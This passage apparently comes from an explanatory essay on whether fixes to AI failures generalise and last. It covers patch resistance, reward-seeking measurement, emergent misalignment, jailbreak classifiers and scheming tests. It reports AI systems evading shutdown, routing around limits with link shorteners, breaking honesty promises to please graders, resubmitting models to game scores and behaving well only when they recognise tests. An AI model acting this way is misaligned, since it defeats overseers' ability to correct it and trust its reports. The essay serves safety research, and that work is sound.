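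The derivation assumes that repairs are perfect and that use doesn't change. If it takes d failures to diagnose each fault, the limit is d times as high. A bad repair can add a new fault, which has been exposed to use only since the day of the repair. When people start using a program in a new way, they may trigger faults that earlier use didn't. The exchanges became less reliable after long service, apparently because the company was installing them at new sites. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the limit to hold again once use settles down, but the way people use a language model may never settle. Further training also changes the whole model, so fixing one failure can make others more or less frequent.

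The number of faults matters even more. If a program had infinitely many infinitely small faults, finding and repairing them would never lower the failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby fear that language models come close to this, with huge numbers of rare defects. But if the number is finite, even if very large, repairs can lower the failure rate. With a million faults, reaching one failure per 1,000 hours would take at most about 370 million hours of use, which a million people could supply in a year at an hour a day. Even then, they would meet up to 1,000 failures a day between them.

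A developer can also estimate how often new kinds will appear, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking. Take a record of T incidents, remove one at random and check whether its kind still appears in the rest. It will be missing only if that kind had occurred exactly once. If n₁ kinds occurred once, the chance of removing one of them is n₁/T. The next incident to arrive is in almost the same position as the removed one, so

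chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ n₁/T

If a team has recorded 200 incidents and 12 of them are each the only one of their kind, about 6% of the next incidents should be of a new kind. This method works whether the number of possible kinds is finite or infinite, provided that the incidents are a fair sample and conditions stay the same. It doesn't estimate how harmful the new kinds will be, and it can't count failures that nobody notices. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Claude, because Anthropic's October report left out the number of incidents.

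Good and Turing's estimate also helps to tell the two discovery curves apart. On the logarithmic curve, the chance that a failure is new falls as σ/T, so at σ = 1.85 only about two kinds of failure should have occurred exactly once, however long the list becomes. On a power-law curve, the kinds that have occurred exactly once remain a fixed share, b, of the list, which is half of the entries if b is 0.5.

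Developers hope to have no incidents of the worst failures. If a model completes 10,000 independent trials without a failure, they can rule out failure rates above about 0.03% with 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would have only a 5% chance of doing so: (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A product used a million times a day could have a rate just below that and still fail about 300 times daily. More generally, n trials without a failure rule out only rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level, so supporting Yao's standard of one failure in a billion would take about three billion such trials.

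The trials also have to resemble real use. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, point out that testers should try each kind of task in proportion to how often it occurs, and give a method for cases where the proportions differ. If only ten of the 10,000 clean trials involved web forms, those ten would be the only evidence about web forms, and the failure rate for such tasks could be as high as 26% at the same level of confidence.

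### The missing measurement

Arbuzov and colleagues propose a measurement to test their theory. Researchers would collect failures from one bounded deployment, such as an assistant that reviews contracts from a single jurisdiction. They would then draw random samples of different sizes and plot the number of distinct kinds of failure against sample size. A curve that levelled off would be evidence of a ceiling. If each tenfold increase in sample size added a constant number of kinds, that would support logarithmic discovery, and if it multiplied the number of kinds by a constant factor, that would support a power law.

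The study would need further precautions to be useful for safety. The model would have to stay the same throughout, and the researchers would have to check randomly chosen transcripts, because users don't report failures they don't notice. Several people would have to sort the failures independently by which fix would stop them, so that the result didn't depend on one person's labels. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts suggests that large developers have enough transcripts for such a study.

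The researchers could then predict what share of the next few months' failures would be of new kinds, and test the prediction. They would also have to plot severe failures separately, because minor ones would dominate a combined curve. If new kinds of minor failure levelled off while new kinds of severe failure kept appearing, the developer would still have no basis for calling the deployment safe, even with a good list of the minor failures.

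## Does a blocked behaviour return in another form?

A system may respond to a fix by doing something similar that the fix doesn't cover. For example, when a tool limited the length of web addresses, several Claude models used link shorteners. Developers therefore can't assume that each fix removes one failure mode from the list and leaves the others unchanged. If most fixes turn out like the limit on address length, developers could keep fixing failures without getting closer to a safe system.

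*Patch resistance*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls a problem "patch-resistant" if most simple fixes move it elsewhere instead of removing it. Such a problem may still have a solution.

### Why the next-best plan may be just as bad

In the standard example, developers write a shutdown function into an AI that can change its own code. The AI deletes the function because it can achieve its goals better if it stays on. The developers then add a million-point penalty for deleting or disabling the function, so the AI writes a program that restarts it after each shutdown. They add another million-point penalty for operating after a shutdown, and the AI builds a second system to pursue its goals while it is off.

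The AI in this story has a reason to stay on even if it has no special attachment to doing so, because almost any goal is easier to reach while it is running. Money and influence help in the same way, and researchers call staying on, gaining money and gaining influence convergent instrumental aims. Each patch blocks one way of staying on but doesn't remove the AI's reason to stay on.

Patch resistance can also come from the complexity of what people value. In another of Arbital's examples, developers want to make people happy and build an AI that maximises smiling. It proposes pinning people's lips into smiles. The developers redefine the goal as pleasure, and it proposes heroin. They exclude artificial drugs, and it proposes altering people's genes so their brains produce natural opiates. A good life has many independent parts, and each new definition captures only some of them. Making this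 AI indifferent to being switched off would solve the shutdown-button problem but wouldn't fix its definition of happiness.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains the mechanism behind both stories. If a system searches for the plan with the highest score, and developers penalise that plan, the system moves to the best plan that the penalty doesn't cover. The new plan will often be similar to the old one, since whatever made the old plan score well probably makes similar plans score well too.

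Suppose a system can think of 1,000 bad plans, which score between 90 and 100, and the best acceptable plan scores 80. If the developers ban each bad plan only when the system chooses it, the system misbehaves 1,000 times before it chooses the acceptable plan. One general rule that took more than 20 points off every bad plan would have worked immediately. A rule that covers only 990 of the bad plans does not help much, because the system picks the highest-scoring of the remaining ten.

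Even a complete set of bans may stop working after an upgrade. If the upgraded system can think of a new bad plan that scores 95, it will choose that plan over the acceptable one. Arbital therefore predicts that fixes made at one level of capability will fail at a much higher one. Between upgrades the system may behave well, which makes the latest patch look successful.

The argument depends on three conditions. The system must be searching for something, so that blocking one result leads it to another. It must also have too many options for anyone to check. A designer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can confirm that no other square is equivalent, but nobody can list every chemical that works like heroin. Finally, the designers must be unable to state exactly what they want. Chess has far too many positions to list, but a program can recognise checkmate, so its designers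 don't have to keep patching the definition of winning.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise one thing and then rule out bad results with improvised penalties, because that design "looks totally doomed". He took the argument as a reason to avoid such designs. The reply was that advanced systems of other designs will probably also maximise something over a huge range of options. Both sides agreed about the mechanism but disagreed about which systems have it.

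For systems in which a blocked behaviour returns in another form, Arbital recommends listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. A list of websites that an agent may visit protects against harmful sites that nobody thought of, though it also keeps the agent from useful ones that aren't on it.

### Eurisko and the damaged ships

Something like this happened in the early 1980s, when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design fleets for a naval war game. The rules required each player to keep part of the fleet's tonnage away from the fighting as fuel tenders. Eurisko suggested using warships as tenders. When a ship in the front line suffered moderate damage, it swapped places with a fresh warship from the rear. The rules explicitly permitted swapping, but players had only done it in desperation near the end of a battle.

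The tournament's directors disliked the result and made swapping slower from 1982. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new design included a ship that, once damaged, fired on itself and sank so it would not slow the rest of the fleet. Like swapping, this kept damaged ships from weakening the fleet, and the directors had blocked only one way of doing that.

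Eurisko fits the theory well because it was a search program with a precise goal and a long rulebook to exploit. The directors wanted believable naval battles, but they could only forbid particular manoeuvres. However, this is a single case, reported by the program's creator, and nobody tried to teach Eurisko what the directors wanted.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, suggested that an AI could learn from the patches. He imagined a cleaning robot that rushes about and breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. The owner forbids it to break blue vases, and it breaks a red one. The robot could infer from what the bans have in common that it shouldn't break any vases, rather than obeying each ban literally.

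Even a ban on breaking white vases requires some generalising, because the robot must apply it in every room and every kind of light, not only in the example that prompted it. Armstrong hoped that a system might go much further and work out from a varied set of patches that it should not imprison small children, even though none of the patches mentioned children. In the example with 1,000 bad plans, such a system would learn the general rule after perhaps a dozen bans.

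One commenter thought neural networks might do this naturally, because they tend to learn simple patterns, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the simplest pattern is sometimes the wrong one. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" explains its rewards more simply than any rule about vases. Armstrong asked whether a system could learn the intended rules without learning to manipulate the people who supply them.

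Arbital raises a different problem, that human values have too many independent parts for a set of examples to cover. This is less of a worry now that language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value. Any current model can explain why a ban on breaking white vases doesn't make it fine to break blue ones. But a model may know a rule and still not follow it, so the objection about the button is now the more serious one.

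### When nobody sees the failure

Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, is more concerned with failures that nobody notices than with visible ones like those of Armstrong's vase-breaking robot. He accepts that people are good at trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. He thinks humanity will probably survive if that works for AI, and that researchers should therefore concentrate on the cases where it doesn't.

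Wentworth compares AI training to a software company whose boss pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers remove the messages, and the software fails silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect. People reward answers that look good to them, so training favours the kinds of mistake that people tend to overlook. This can happen even if the model isn't clever and doesn't intend to deceive, and this makes the remaining problems harder to find and fix.

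Developers may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator and getting one that works exactly as promised. Nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing the generator doesn't lead anyone to ask. Leaded petrol, a real example of a similar problem, made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test could not have shown the damage lead would do to people over decades.

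Sometimes the goal is hard to measure. Borrowing an example from Christiano, Wentworth points out that someone can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because votes are easy to count. Trial and error works less well for learning how to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because a successful manipulation might leave him as satisfied as a good explanation.

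Companies have always hidden problems from themselves, and Wentworth argues that humanity survived this because twentieth-century technology made it hard to kill everyone. His argument is a good reason to study hidden failures, but it doesn't establish how common they are. Developers can also notice problems without relying on the people who rate answers. For example, Anthropic found the false police tip by searching transcripts, although it took more than two months.

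The researcher and novelist Max Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, agrees with Wentworth that gradual improvement probably won't produce a superintelligent AI that reliably accepts correction. But he doesn't think failure is certain. He imagines developers starting with an AI about as capable as a large team of very intelligent people. They can read its reasoning, examine its internals and set traps for it, and they have trained it to report its own flaws. He guesses that a sudden jump in capability has a 25% chance of ruining the project, deception or hidden problems 50%, and confusion about the goal 70%. The chance of avoiding all three is then

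0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

Harms describes these figures as thinking out loud. They also depend on the three dangers being independent. If the same projects tended to suffer all three, the chance of success could be as high as 30%, the chance of avoiding confusion about the goal.

A critic replied that training can reward reports that sound like honest self-examination, but can't directly reward the examination. Harms answered with an analogy. If a student passes harder and harder algebra tests with the teacher out of the room, at some point it is reasonable to say that the student knows algebra. But those tests measure ability, and the dispute about AI is over why a model behaves well. Good behaviour is weak evidence of the reason for it if the model knows that someone is watching.

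### Whether language models work this way

Language models mostly produce whatever training has made likely, rather than listing their options and choosing the one with the highest score, and this makes patches more useful. If a system chooses at random among 1,000 bad plans and 1,000 acceptable ones, a rule against 990 of the bad plans reduces its chance of choosing badly from 50% to about 1%. The same rule had no effect on the system that always took the best plan.

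Real models are somewhere in between. An agent that tries one approach after another until something works is much closer to a search program than a chatbot answering a single question is. Reinforcement learning is also a kind of search for high-scoring outputs, even if the model never plans anything. Penalising the misbehaviour that a monitor detects can therefore teach a model forms of misbehaviour that the monitor misses, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*.

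Training could also produce a more general version of Armstrong's button problem. As long as the scoring matches what developers want, a model that does what they want behaves identically to one that does whatever it expects to score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two models apart. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers.

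They changed what a model believed about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work in training. To do this, they trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. According to these, the grader preferred one style of computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured

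R(grader prefers f, leadership prefers the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, leadership prefers f)

where R is how often the model uses style f. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have recognised a test and behaved accordingly. The method also gave the right answer on short programming tasks for models that the team had deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership.

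Højmark and colleagues applied it to versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average, though the trend varied between sets. When the documents contrasted two parties other than the grader, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training.

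Another test made the model choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were higher when the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing than when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, by a factor of roughly 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version's 87% rate was close to its rate before it read any documents, so the large change came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty, which made the model much better behaved. A developer who saw only that improvement could easily think the dishonesty was gone.

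Højmark and colleagues think reward-seeking may be hard to train away. When a model has learned the wrong rule, developers usually add training examples in which the wrong rule and the right one lead to different actions. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will pass the new examples too. Penalising a bad action may teach it only that graders check for that action in that kind of situation. It could then do something similar where it expects no check, which would fit the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument.

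The study measures the motive but doesn't test whether another behaviour replaces a blocked one. Its results also come mostly from programming tasks and don't show how o3 behaved after safety training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses why such a motive might spread. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. More varied training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy mathematical model, hypothesises that it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

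In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough. A simple count makes this plausible. Suppose training consists of 10,000 exercises, split equally among ten kinds. Training can strengthen a trick that works on only one kind at most 1,000 times, but it can strengthen a strategy that works on every kind, such as reward-seeking, up to 10,000 times. With 1,000 kinds, the limit for the trick falls to ten, while the limit for the general strategy stays at 10,000.

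This is a problem for developers, because more varied training is an obvious way to stop a fix from being too narrow. But the count favours any general strategy, including honestly doing what people ask. That strategy and reward-seeking earn different rewards only where the grader rewards something developers don't want, so developers who add variety also need accurate graders. OpenAI has some evidence that training models in traits such as honesty and openness to correction can make them behave better more broadly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training might favour, and says it is "far from certain" that any of them will arise.

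### An experiment that could settle it

Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists "Will training against misaligned preferences fail?" among its central questions. To find out, researchers could patch one bad behaviour and then count its relatives as well. A useful measure would be

s = rise in related bad behaviours / fall in the blocked behaviour

Suppose a patch cuts the share of tasks in which an agent misuses access tokens from 10% to zero, while other ways of getting round restrictions rise from 2% to 9%. Then s is 7/10, and other workarounds have replaced most of the blocked misuse. If the other workarounds had fallen as well, s would be negative, and the agent would have learned something like Armstrong's general rule. The researchers would need to detect the other workarounds with monitors that weren't used in training, since the model might have learned to avoid the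 ones that were.

Researchers could repeat the experiment on increasingly capable models. If Arbital's argument is right, s will rise as models find more alternatives, whereas Armstrong hopes that better models will understand the point of a patch sooner. In a second test, using the method of Højmark and colleagues, researchers could patch a model, then train one copy to believe that graders still penalise the behaviour and another to believe that graders no longer care. If the behaviour came back only in the second copy, the patch would have taught the model what graders check without reducing its willingness to misbehave.

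## How far fixes have generalised and lasted in language models

Researchers already have some evidence on four questions about a fix: whether it stops the original failure, whether it stops variants that weren't used to develop it, whether it survives later training, and whether it causes new harm. Most studies cover the first question and part of the second, but few check whether a fix lasts.

### Symptoms and causes in ordinary software

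Ordinary software is a useful comparison because engineers can usually trace a failure to its cause. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could repair 213 security flaws in 32 projects written in C or C++. Each agent received the code, an input that made the program crash and a report of the crash. Many earlier benchmarks accepted a repair if the program no longer crashed on that input. Shen and colleagues also tried related inputs that triggered the same flaw, and checked that harmless inputs still gave the right results by comparing each repaired program with a copy they had corrected themselves.

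The most successful agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks but passed every check in only 59.2%. In 81 tasks, its patch stopped the crash but failed at least one other check. In 41 of these, the agent had treated only the symptom, usually by adding a check to the code near the line where the program crashed. Claude Code did the same in 47 of its 87 such patches.

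In a case from an older benchmark, a Ruby interpreter crashed because the part that translates programs sometimes passed on a list of values in the wrong form. The agent added a check only to the part that crashed. Other functions that read such lists could still crash, and some programs would finish but give wrong answers. A different agent stopped a crash in nDPI, a program that analyses network traffic, by deleting the whole feature that contained it.

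More money made little difference. Raising the limit from $5 to $25 per task took Codex only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause was away from where the program crashed, so these figures probably exaggerate the problem for software in general. But they also had a correct repair to compare fixes with. Nobody can write a correct repair for a language model, so its developers have to judge a fix by the model's behaviour alone.

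### Ten measurable failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for fixes to ten failures:

- agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy)
- complying with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks)
- obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support (hallucination)
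- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

The models were small and open, with about 2 to 7 billion weights. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could build on each other's results, but they could not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

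Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Because a geometric mean multiplies the shares together, a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero.

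To test for variants, Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark per failure from the agents. For all ten failures, the model trained with the agents' top method did better on this benchmark than the original model. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The team then used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents situations meant to provoke a failure and another grades the response. The retrained models did better than the originals on almost every failure and conversation length.

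The size of the improvement varied widely. On Petri's scale of 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, the best method for prompt injection lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the possible improvement. The best method for deception lowered the score only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% by the same measure, although it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. A deception method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 in the audit, so the agents' later gains on the benchmarks had no measurable benefit there.

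The deception fix shows how a patch can target a rule instead of a phrase. The small model could name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but would answer Sydney if a user pressed it or had already written Sydney in the text. The agent built pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model learned to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. Training it to ignore added text might have made it ignore legitimate instructions too.

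Varied tests turned out to be essential, because methods developed on a single benchmark generalised poorly. The best method from a team of agents using one prompt injection benchmark closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had not seen, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Three more teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark. Their typical agents closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on their own benchmark, but on the others the winning methods were on average no better than no training. This fits Armstrong's hope that a varied set of patches can teach a rule that one patch can't.

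### Agents against experienced researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and covered seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

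The paper acknowledges that the comparison was uneven. The researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it was partly due to luck. A fairer comparison would give people the same chance to try again. The team also tested whether agents benefit from human guidance by starting 30 runs from a researcher's idea and 30 without one. Both sets of runs did about equally well.

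A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method.

### What the fixes cost

The reported methods passed Chen and colleagues' checks on general ability, but these could detect only large losses. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With 200 test prompts, the check would reliably reject a method only if its score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Any single fall might be chance, but if each fix were equally likely to raise or lower the score, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times (1/2¹⁰). Several fixes shared a starting model, which makes ten falls by chance somewhat more likely, but a real loss is still the better explanation.

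A second experiment tested whether reducing one kind of harm increases another. Twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger models, trying to reduce ten kinds of harm at once. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on GLM-4-32B and from 6.54 to 4.30 on Qwen2.5-72B, and the scores for all ten kinds improved. So harm didn't just shift among the ten kinds, as patch resistance suggests it would.

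Reducing harm could also make the model less helpful. On GLM-4-32B, the best method allowed under the rules closed about 22% of the gap. Another method closed 48% but was excluded because it made the model refuse harmless requests more often. A developer who measured only harm would have chosen that method and thought it more than twice as good.

The team then tried a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on the audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only ten failures, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the full training.

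### What "well-characterized" excludes

In the paper's title, a "well characterised" failure is one that researchers can already name and score. This excludes failures that nobody has noticed and failures too rare to appear in a benchmark. For example, an agent could not have trained Claude to stop inventing murder tips unless someone had first thought to test for it. Some failures may also appear only when an agent works for days, in which case each attempt at a fix would take far longer than 30 minutes.

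In other cases people can't reliably tell good work from bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research in these cases could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents spot. Developers would then trust a fix that had failed. Chen and colleagues avoid this danger by choosing failures with ready-made tests, so their success is little evidence of how well fixes would work on the harder problems. They also didn't check whether their fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

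### A filter built from examples of misuse

Developers can also train a filter, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version. The company writes down which kinds of content are harmful and which are allowed, generates many artificial examples of both, and trains classifiers on them. If a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples. The first version checked requests and answers separately.

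Testers found ways past the earlier system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a replacement that evaluates each answer together with the request. A probe that needs very little compute reads the guarded model's activations during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

In the table below, a serious breach is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

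| System | Computing cost, compared with the earlier design | Serious breaches per 100,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the last system over roughly 1,736 hours and found one serious breach. No attack got comparably detailed answers to all eight questions. The system's catch rate depends on which attacks one counts. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier testing, attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against a probe alone, and less often against a probe and classifier together. The probe's judgements overlapped less with a classifier's than two classifiers' judgements did with each other,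 and layered safeguards depend on such differences.

The cost saving is clear, but the evidence for greater security is weaker. If the new system were as easy to breach as the earlier design, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 serious breaches in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the rewards for testers changed. Experts working outside the reward programme found general-purpose attacks on the third system in the table, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

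Anthropic ran the new filter in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 per million requests. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the false refusal rate was at most 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers, but Anthropic's later version of that design refused only 0.073%.

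When developers retrain the model, a separate classifier keeps working, but the probe might not, because retraining can change the activations it reads. Anthropic would have to test the probe again after each update and perhaps retrain it.

### How narrow training spreads

Retraining a model to fix one failure is narrow training, which can also change the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, reports that the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the retrained model said that AI should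 enslave humanity.

Emergent misalignment, as Betley and colleagues call it, can also result from training on data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced it by training models on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini.

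Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after the training. One feature that became more active also responds strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the retrained models. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, and that training on bad answers then strengthens a character who gives them, along with the rest of that character's behaviour.

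*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for the spread is contested and cites evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially when a different judge grades the same answers, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. No one has found an easy way to keep the training narrow. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules, but none produced a model that learned the narrow task just as well and behaved clearly better elsewhere.

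Good behaviour can spread too. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code. The share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice, unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%.

The health advice did less to fix the original failure. At the end of the repair, the model trained on it was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours became less common but stayed slightly above their original level. Wang and colleagues say their result applies to this kind of misalignment and doesn't mean light retraining can fix every other kind.

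### Repairs that pass the usual tests

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for misalignment that ordinary tests of these repairs would miss. They asked the usual questions, then repeated them in a form that resembled the harmful training examples.

To test whether retraining could fix misalignment, researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The retrained model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When it was told to format its answers like computer code, misaligned answers were ten times as common, but still only 0.41% of the total.

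Mixing good and bad examples in the same training was much less effective. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions and 22.3% with the coding format. For GPT-4.1, the rate with the coding format was 31.2%. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and the poisonous ones were all for fish. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

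If a developer accidentally leaves some bad examples in a large dataset, inspecting the model's internal features might help reveal the problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used in training its production models. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable in context, so the model is less likely to become bad in general. The researchers used a dataset that teaches GPT-4.1 to answer like Adolf Hitler when a question has a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests using that format, but most training runs with inoculation reduced this to 1% or less. When the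 researchers added the training instruction to the test prompts, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, the opposite of the one used in training, often brought the persona back.

In that setting, the fix made the failure worse than before whenever a certain cue was present. The results varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculation instruction worked better. Conditions closer to Anthropic's also helped. In a separate experiment with false trivia, repeating the training instruction produced 11.6% misaligned answers when GPT-4.1 had learned from its own answers, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's.

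Other researchers have tried to repair or prevent emergent misalignment inside the model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) changed single features in four open models and brought the misalignment rates of misaligned versions close to normal. A steering vector for honesty worked less well on Llama-3.3-70B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Training on risky financial data had raised the model's misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and two forms of steering reduced them only to 24.2% and 20.8%.

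*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a stronger result for prevention. The researchers identified a small set of directions in a model's activations and removed them throughout the narrow training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, and answers became more coherent. Removing the same directions from the weight updates instead made no difference. But the researchers knew which misbehaviour they wanted to prevent, and a developer facing an unknown failure would first have to find the right directions.

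### Later training and recognisable tests

Further training can weaken a model's safety training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes work from 2023 and 2024 in which a little further training, sometimes on harmless examples, made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The models' developers had made refusal more likely without removing the ability to comply.

In more recent experiments, Wang and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o on incorrect advice, one that had already had safety training and one that had not. Both became about equally misaligned. Safety training did help in reinforcement learning, where the safety-trained o3-mini became less misaligned than the version without it. The researchers advise developers to check data near the end of training with particular care.

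If 120 good examples can undo the effects of 6,000 bad ones, a small number of bad examples might undo the repair just as quickly. To find out, someone would have to retrain the repaired model on other data and test it again.

Tests can also overstate how well a fix works if the model recognises them as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognised no tests before a fix, and the fix only taught it to recognise 90% of them, its misbehaviour in tests would fall from 10% to 1% with no improvement in real use.

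In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models against covert behaviour, such as hiding their actions from the people in charge. A fall in covert behaviour after this training could mean that the model has become more honest or better at noticing tests. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) calls a model's recognition of tests "a standing confounder" for tests of scheming.

Researchers can look for signs that a model has recognised a test, but a model may recognise one without saying so. *Training Natural Schemers* describes two ways of searching a model's written reasoning for such signs and one way of asking the model directly. On one benchmark, the ordinary model and a control mentioned being tested in 6% to 23% of cases, while a model trained to behave differently when unsupervised did so in at most 1%. In their larger experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that made a model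 more likely to say it was in a test. That rule would miss a model that recognised the test silently.

### The four tests and the missing experiment

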